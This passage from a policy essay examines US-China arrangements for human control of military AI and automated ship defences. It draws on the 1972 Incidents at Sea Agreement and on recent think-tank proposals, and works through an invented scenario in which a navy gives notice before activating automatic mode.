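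The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together on AI safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reported nothing about military decisions, but it did report that the two sides would draw up an "action plan" for a relationship of strategic stability. That plan might one day cover military decisions. Neither government has issued a written statement of the understanding Bessent described, and according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither has explained how it would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

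Bessent may have summarised the conversation fairly, but an oral understanding that only one side has described gives an officer little guidance. The two countries also lack a common vocabulary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that American and Chinese experts had been working on a shared glossary of AI terms but had not finished it. It also reported that the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from the American terms. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

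Each government has also written its own rules to allow automatic ship defences. The 2023 directive does not require its special review for supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China listed the features of weapons it found unacceptable. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, which doesn't describe a gun with an off switch. Chinese warships carry automatic guns much like Phalanx, so Beijing has no more reason than Washington to want a strict reading of what Bessent said.

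### A declaration that both governments declined

In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in a series that began in The Hague in 2023. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its declaration, *Pathways to Action*, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused.

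Both governments had accepted language of this kind before. China had endorsed the 2023 declaration, and the United States had endorsed the 2024 one, which China declined. The Spanish text drew on a report by an international expert commission that wanted human responsibility built in from a system's design to its use, and a ban on AI authorising nuclear strikes. A navy could comply with all of this and still switch its systems to automatic mode in a crisis without telling anyone.

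### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

People who want rules for automated weapons often start from an agreement between the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s the two fleets constantly harassed each other, with ships cutting across each other's bows and aircraft flying low over carriers. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after passing close to the carrier *Essex*. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

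Its rules concern behaviour that sailors can see from another ship's bridge. Ships that shadow the other fleet must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not manoeuvre in ways that endanger or hinder the ships they are watching. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them.

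The agreement also told crews to use flag, light or sound signals that both sides already knew to announce that they were about to launch aircraft or were exercising with a submarine. The two navies later added special signals of their own. Each side must broadcast a warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any activity on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. This is the closest the agreement comes to requiring notice of a weapon's activity.

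Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. American negotiators resisted, partly because fixed limits would have hampered surveillance. The agreement only set up a committee to consider the matter, and the committee never settled on any numbers, so each captain still had to judge what "well clear" meant.

The yearly review probably did the most to keep the agreement alive. Officers from both navies met away from the press to go through the past year's incidents, using photographs and logs. Naval attachés handled complaints between meetings. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut most other military contacts. Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist who studied the agreement in 1985, called it a quiet success, and American naval officials reported far fewer serious incidents than in the 1960s.

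The 1972 agreement did not stop either side from doing what its leaders wanted. In October 1973, just after the American alert, the Soviet Mediterranean squadron practised attacks using American carriers as the targets. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea. Moscow regarded those waters as its own, and the agreement, which covers the high seas, arguably did not apply there. The agreement did reduce the number of dangerous incidents that neither capital had ordered. A mistaken shot by an automatic defence would be an incident of that kind, which is a good reason to use the agreement as a model.

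The model needs changes, though. A captain who wants automatic mode in six hours cannot give three to five days' warning, and an automatic gun that turns to track a passing aircraft may break the rule against aiming even though no sailor chose to aim it.

The United States and China already have similar but weaker agreements. Since 1998 their officers have had a forum for yearly talks on safety at sea, and in 2014 their defence ministries signed memoranda on encounters between ships and on giving notice of major military activities. China cancelled the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The talks are least likely to be available in a crisis, when they would be most useful. This was much less true of the Soviet-American reviews.

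### Proposals since 2021

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They wanted to adapt the approach of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement to vehicles that steer, and perhaps shoot, without a person directing each step. The new agreement would set rules for how these vehicles behave near another state's forces, so that an odd manoeuvre would be less likely to start a fight. It would also reduce doubt about how much human intention lay behind a machine's behaviour. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that others could recognise them, and agreeing on areas where they would not operate.

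Three years later CNAS (2024) found that successful confidence-building measures had been rare, but saw promise in verifiable ones that extend existing rules on safety at sea and in the air. It recommended amending existing US-China agreements, and an article in War on the Rocks argued for the same change so that they would cover uncrewed systems. Amending these agreements is easier than negotiating a new treaty, but the change would apply only to vehicles with no one aboard, so it would not cover a destroyer with 300 sailors and its missile defences on automatic.

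The most detailed recent proposals came in September 2026 from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) has an American author, Melanie Sisson, and a Chinese one, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson would give humans sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, while Jiang would bar AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and would add protections for energy, finance and health care.

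Jiang also proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term for different amounts of autonomy. In addition, Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software automatically responded to suspicious activity and the other took the response for an attack, officials could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed any of these proposals.

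Other proposals are mainly about how officials should talk. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests regular talks to agree on definitions, share information, set up procedures for reporting incidents and review each incident afterwards. These talks would do much of what the yearly review set up in 1972 does, but for AI in general. Lonergan, whose work on cyber escalation is more reassuring than most, judges the September arrangements as confidence-building measures. She argues that they are not arms control, since they restrain neither side and include no enforcement or verification.

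Perry World House has started a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept. It expects this to be easier than traditional arms control, which has stalled. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so a rule agreed now would apply to their systems for years, contrary to the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up. Some standards for testing AI are already public because private companies develop much of the technology, so negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programs.

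An earlier Brookings analysis separates rules meant to make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from preparations meant to limit the harm if one happens. Red lines belong to the first group and hotlines to the second. A duty to give notice of activation would partly serve both purposes. Of these proposals, only the autonomous incidents agreement could easily be extended to include such a duty.

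| Rule | Can outsiders see whether a state keeps it? | Does it involve notice? | Would a breach be more alarming because of the rule? | Does it help with standing down? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans decide on nuclear use (Biden and Xi, Jiang) | No | No | Yes, and it should be | No |
| Humans alone start cyberattacks on nuclear command and vital infrastructure (Sisson) | They see an intruder, but not who or what sent it | No | Yes, and it should be | No |
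| Hotline or incident channel (September 2026, Jiang, IAPS) | No, it carries only words | After an incident, unless officials also use it beforehand | It bans nothing | It could carry the message |
| Autonomous incidents agreement (Horowitz and Scharre) | They can see behaviour, but not the mode | It could | Only if it limits modes | It could set out the steps |

### Whether anyone can see the mode

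In June 1998 Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that the United States and China would stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Targeting was a software setting that neither country could check from outside, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The promise was a friendly gesture that neither side could sensibly have relied on in a crisis. A promise to keep air defences under manual control would be much the same.

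Marking would not solve this. A ship could fly a flag or show a light to signal that its defences were automatic, just as ships already signal that they are launching aircraft. People would have good reason to heed that signal even if they suspected a bluff, because being wrong could kill them. But no pilot should risk an aircraft on a signal that a sailor is in charge of the guns, because it could be false.

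Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, suggested in 2013 a way to check afterwards that a person had authorised a shot. The weapon system would store a record of each engagement, including what the operator saw and did. The state would deposit with someone else a short code computed from the record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a disputed shot, inspectors could open the record and compare it with the code. This would expose tampering but not a record that was false from the start. It would have spared outsiders some guessing about the aircraft lost over Kuwait in March 2026. However, states would have to let inspectors see what their sensors saw, which Japan and South Korea refused to do for each other in 2018.

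The 1972 rules avoided the problem because they governed conduct, and a rule on activation could do the same. The navy would promise that, whatever the setting, its ships would fire without warning only at objects of a certain speed and height, inside a certain area and until a certain time. The other side could not see the software, but it would find out if a missile came down outside the area, and it could see whether ordinary patrol flights along the edge went unharmed.

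Sisson's rule on cyberattacks would work less well, because the victim would see an attack on its command network whether a person or a program had started it. The difference would affect only how much blame the victim assigned. The rule could still make such attacks rarer if each side's lawyers and officers took it seriously.

### Notice as reassurance and as threat

Telling a rival that weapons now operate automatically can be both a safety warning and a threat. In the framework by Sacks described earlier, the unmanned blockade deters because the attacker receives this message. A state that wanted only to prevent accidents would send nearly the same message.

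The wording of a warning can matter a great deal, because naming a danger zone can lead people to conclude that they are safe everywhere else. In April 1982, during the Falklands War, Britain announced a zone of 200 nautical miles around the islands in which it might attack Argentine ships. On 23 April it also warned Argentina that it would treat any approach amounting to a threat to its forces as hostile, wherever it happened. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* about 35 miles outside the zone, killing 323 people. Many Argentines had thought that ships outside the zone were safe and called the sinking a crime, although the ship's captain, Héctor Bonzo, later accepted that it was an act of war.

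How a state sends the notice probably matters as much as what is in it. Putin gave his February 2022 order on television, along with a complaint about NATO, and foreign governments took it as a threat before they knew what it meant. If one naval duty officer sends another a standard form with no demand attached, leaders on the other side have less reason to feel challenged. A president who announced the activation would also stake their reputation on keeping the mode on.

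The main weakness of the hotline proposals is that the notice may not reach anyone. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, wrote in War on the Rocks that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A one-way notice in an agreed form would suit that system better than a conversation, because nobody in Beijing would have to decide what to say.

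A notice also helps an attacker. If a navy announces that its software ignores anything slower than an airliner, its rival may send slow drones. The navy will therefore want to keep its rules vague, which makes them less reassuring.

### When a ban makes matters worse

In the worked example at the start, activation raised a rival's estimate of an attack from 5% to 14% if defenders used automatic mode fairly often, and to 49% if they hardly ever did. Now suppose that the two sides ban automatic mode, and that a defender breaks the ban in only 1% of crises. Out of 1,000 crises, 45 activations would come from attackers, as before, and 9.5 from defenders:

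45 / (45 + 9.5) ≈ 83%

The ban has turned an ordinary precaution into near proof of an attack. But it would also deter some attackers from using the mode openly, which would lower the estimated chance that activation means an attack. If only 18% of attackers still activated the mode, instead of 90%, the estimate would return to 49%. The effect therefore depends on who keeps the ban, which a rival would have to guess.

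A serious objection to banning automatic missile defences on ships is that captains who expect an attack will need them, and some will break the ban. The same objection would apply to Bessent's widest wording, that humans should be involved in any military decision, if anyone enforced it literally. The US and Chinese navies would then both be in breach as soon as a crisis became dangerous.

The objection has little force for nuclear launch. Hardly any state needs a computer that can launch nuclear weapons by itself, so a state that activates one after promising not to should frighten people. The 2024 statement would be consistent with the version of Perimeter in which a crew takes the last step, and a defender might argue that switching that version on calms a leader who would otherwise launch in a hurry. The objection is also weak for the cyber red lines, because a government that lets software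 attack another country's nuclear command network during a crisis can't complain if the victim assumes the worst.

A rule requiring notice of activation falls between the two. Defenders would not need to break the rule to use the automated mode, and an unannounced activation would become the cause for alarm. The rule would be fair as long as giving notice only slightly disadvantages a defender.

### Who stands down first

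None of the public arrangements of 2024 to 2026 covers returning to normal. In November 1962 McNamara hesitated to lower the alert of the air defence units because Moscow would notice, and the Americans lowered it only when Soviet steps gave them a reason. An automatic mode poses the opposite problem, because an adversary would not notice a switch back to manual. A government gets no credit for switching back unless it can show that it has done so.

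One encouraging precedent dates from 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off the alert they had kept for more than thirty years, without waiting for an agreement, and invited Moscow to respond. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for Soviet bombers. Both air forces moved the bombers' nuclear weapons into storage, which takes hours or days to undo and is far easier to observe than switching an automated system on or off. But Bush and Gorbachev were on good terms, and no crisis was under way.

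For software, the most practical substitute is an expiry date. If every notice runs out after a fixed time unless the navy renews it, the navy stands down by default and has to explain any decision to keep the mode on. Neither government has to stand down first, because both promised an end in advance. But the rival then knows when the defences are due to change, and a nervous captain will be tempted to leave the mode on and say nothing. The navy can reduce the temptation by keeping the guns manned and ready after the notice lapses, with a sailor approving each shot.

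An outsider could still judge only by the navy's conduct. After the lapse, the navy would cancel its warning to pilots and let the rival's patrol aircraft come as close as they used to. The pilots on the first flights would be trusting the navy, which is perhaps why the rival might send a drone first.

### A notice, hour by hour

Two invented countries, A and B, both claim an island. Five of A's warships are escorting supply ships to it. Aircraft from B fly past the ships most days, usually about 5 kilometres away.

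Suppose the two navies had agreed years before that each would send a standard form to the other's headquarters at least six hours before putting its ship defences into automatic mode. The form would give the area, the start time, an end time no more than 48 hours later, and the kind of object the ships may fire at without a human decision. Both navies would practise this twice a year and review the results at a yearly meeting.

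A's notice covers a square of sea 60 nautical miles on each side. A promises to keep its ships at least 15 nautical miles, or about 28 kilometres, inside the edges. A ship's radar can detect a sea-skimming missile from about 26 kilometres away, so an aircraft outside the square is beyond the range at which the ships could automatically engage such a target. The defences will fire automatically only at objects that are flying lower than 100 metres, faster than 200 metres per second and towards a ship. A patrol aircraft normally flies higher and slower than this.

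The limits confine A's ships to the inner 30 by 30 miles, a quarter of the square, so B now knows roughly where to look for them.

The table compares an identically worded notice in two cases, one where the rule exists and one where B has never seen anything like it.

| Hour | What happens | B's likely reading without the rule | B's likely reading with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A sees B's anti-ship missile launchers leave their base. The fleet commander asks for automatic mode. | B knows nothing yet. | The same. |
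| 2 | A sends the notice, valid from hour 8 to hour 56. | Diplomats see a claim to the sea around the island. Officers ask what A plans to do at hour 8. | The duty officer recognises the form and warns the pilots. Leaders learn that A expects trouble. |
| 8 | The ships switch to automatic mode. | Nothing visible changes, and staff search the radar data for signs of an attack. | Staff log the start and watch A's airfields as they did before. |
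| 11 | B sends a patrol aircraft to look. | It may fly the usual route, to reject the claim or because nobody told the crew. The software ignores it, but a nervous sailor may lock on to it. | It flies along the edge of the square. |
| 30 | A false radar return makes one ship fire. The missile falls into the sea inside the square. | Somebody has opened fire in a crisis. B may disperse its launchers or shoot back. | B can see that the missile came down inside the square, where it had no aircraft. A reports the error within minutes. |
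| 50 | A decides whether to renew. | Letting the notice lapse would look like giving in to B's protests, so A is inclined to renew. | A can let it lapse without comment. |
| 56 | The notice ends and A's crews go back to approving each shot. | B suspects a trick and keeps its aircraft away or its launchers ready. | B sends a drone along the old route, and then an aircraft. |

The rule matters most at hour 30. It makes sure that nobody is in the way of the false launch and gives B a simple test of whether the explanation is true, but it does not prevent the launch.

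Another set of invented numbers shows the difference at hour 2. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A plans to attack, and that an attacker would send such a notice in 60% of cases to protect its fleet. Without the rule, B doesn't know how often a frightened defender would send one and guesses 10%. Out of 1,000 crises, 60 notices would come from attackers and 90 from defenders, so a notice raises B's estimate of the chance of attack to 40%. With the rule and years of practice, B knows that defenders send the notice in about half of all crises. That makes 450 notices from defenders, and B's estimate rises only to 12%.

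An attacker could exploit that second figure. Country A could send the form routinely and strike at hour 9, and the notice would have given B no extra warning. B could not safely treat the form as a promise of peace, and would have to watch for other signs of attack, such as aircraft being loaded or troops boarding ships. The large exercises that NATO and the Soviet Union held every year had the same drawback.

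The six-hour wait is the other weak point. If A detects missiles already in flight, no captain will wait, so the rule needs an exception that lets a ship activate the system first and report afterwards. The exception would rarely be needed, but a navy that wanted to hide its preparations could use it every time. B could detect this only at the yearly meeting, by checking how often there had actually been missiles.
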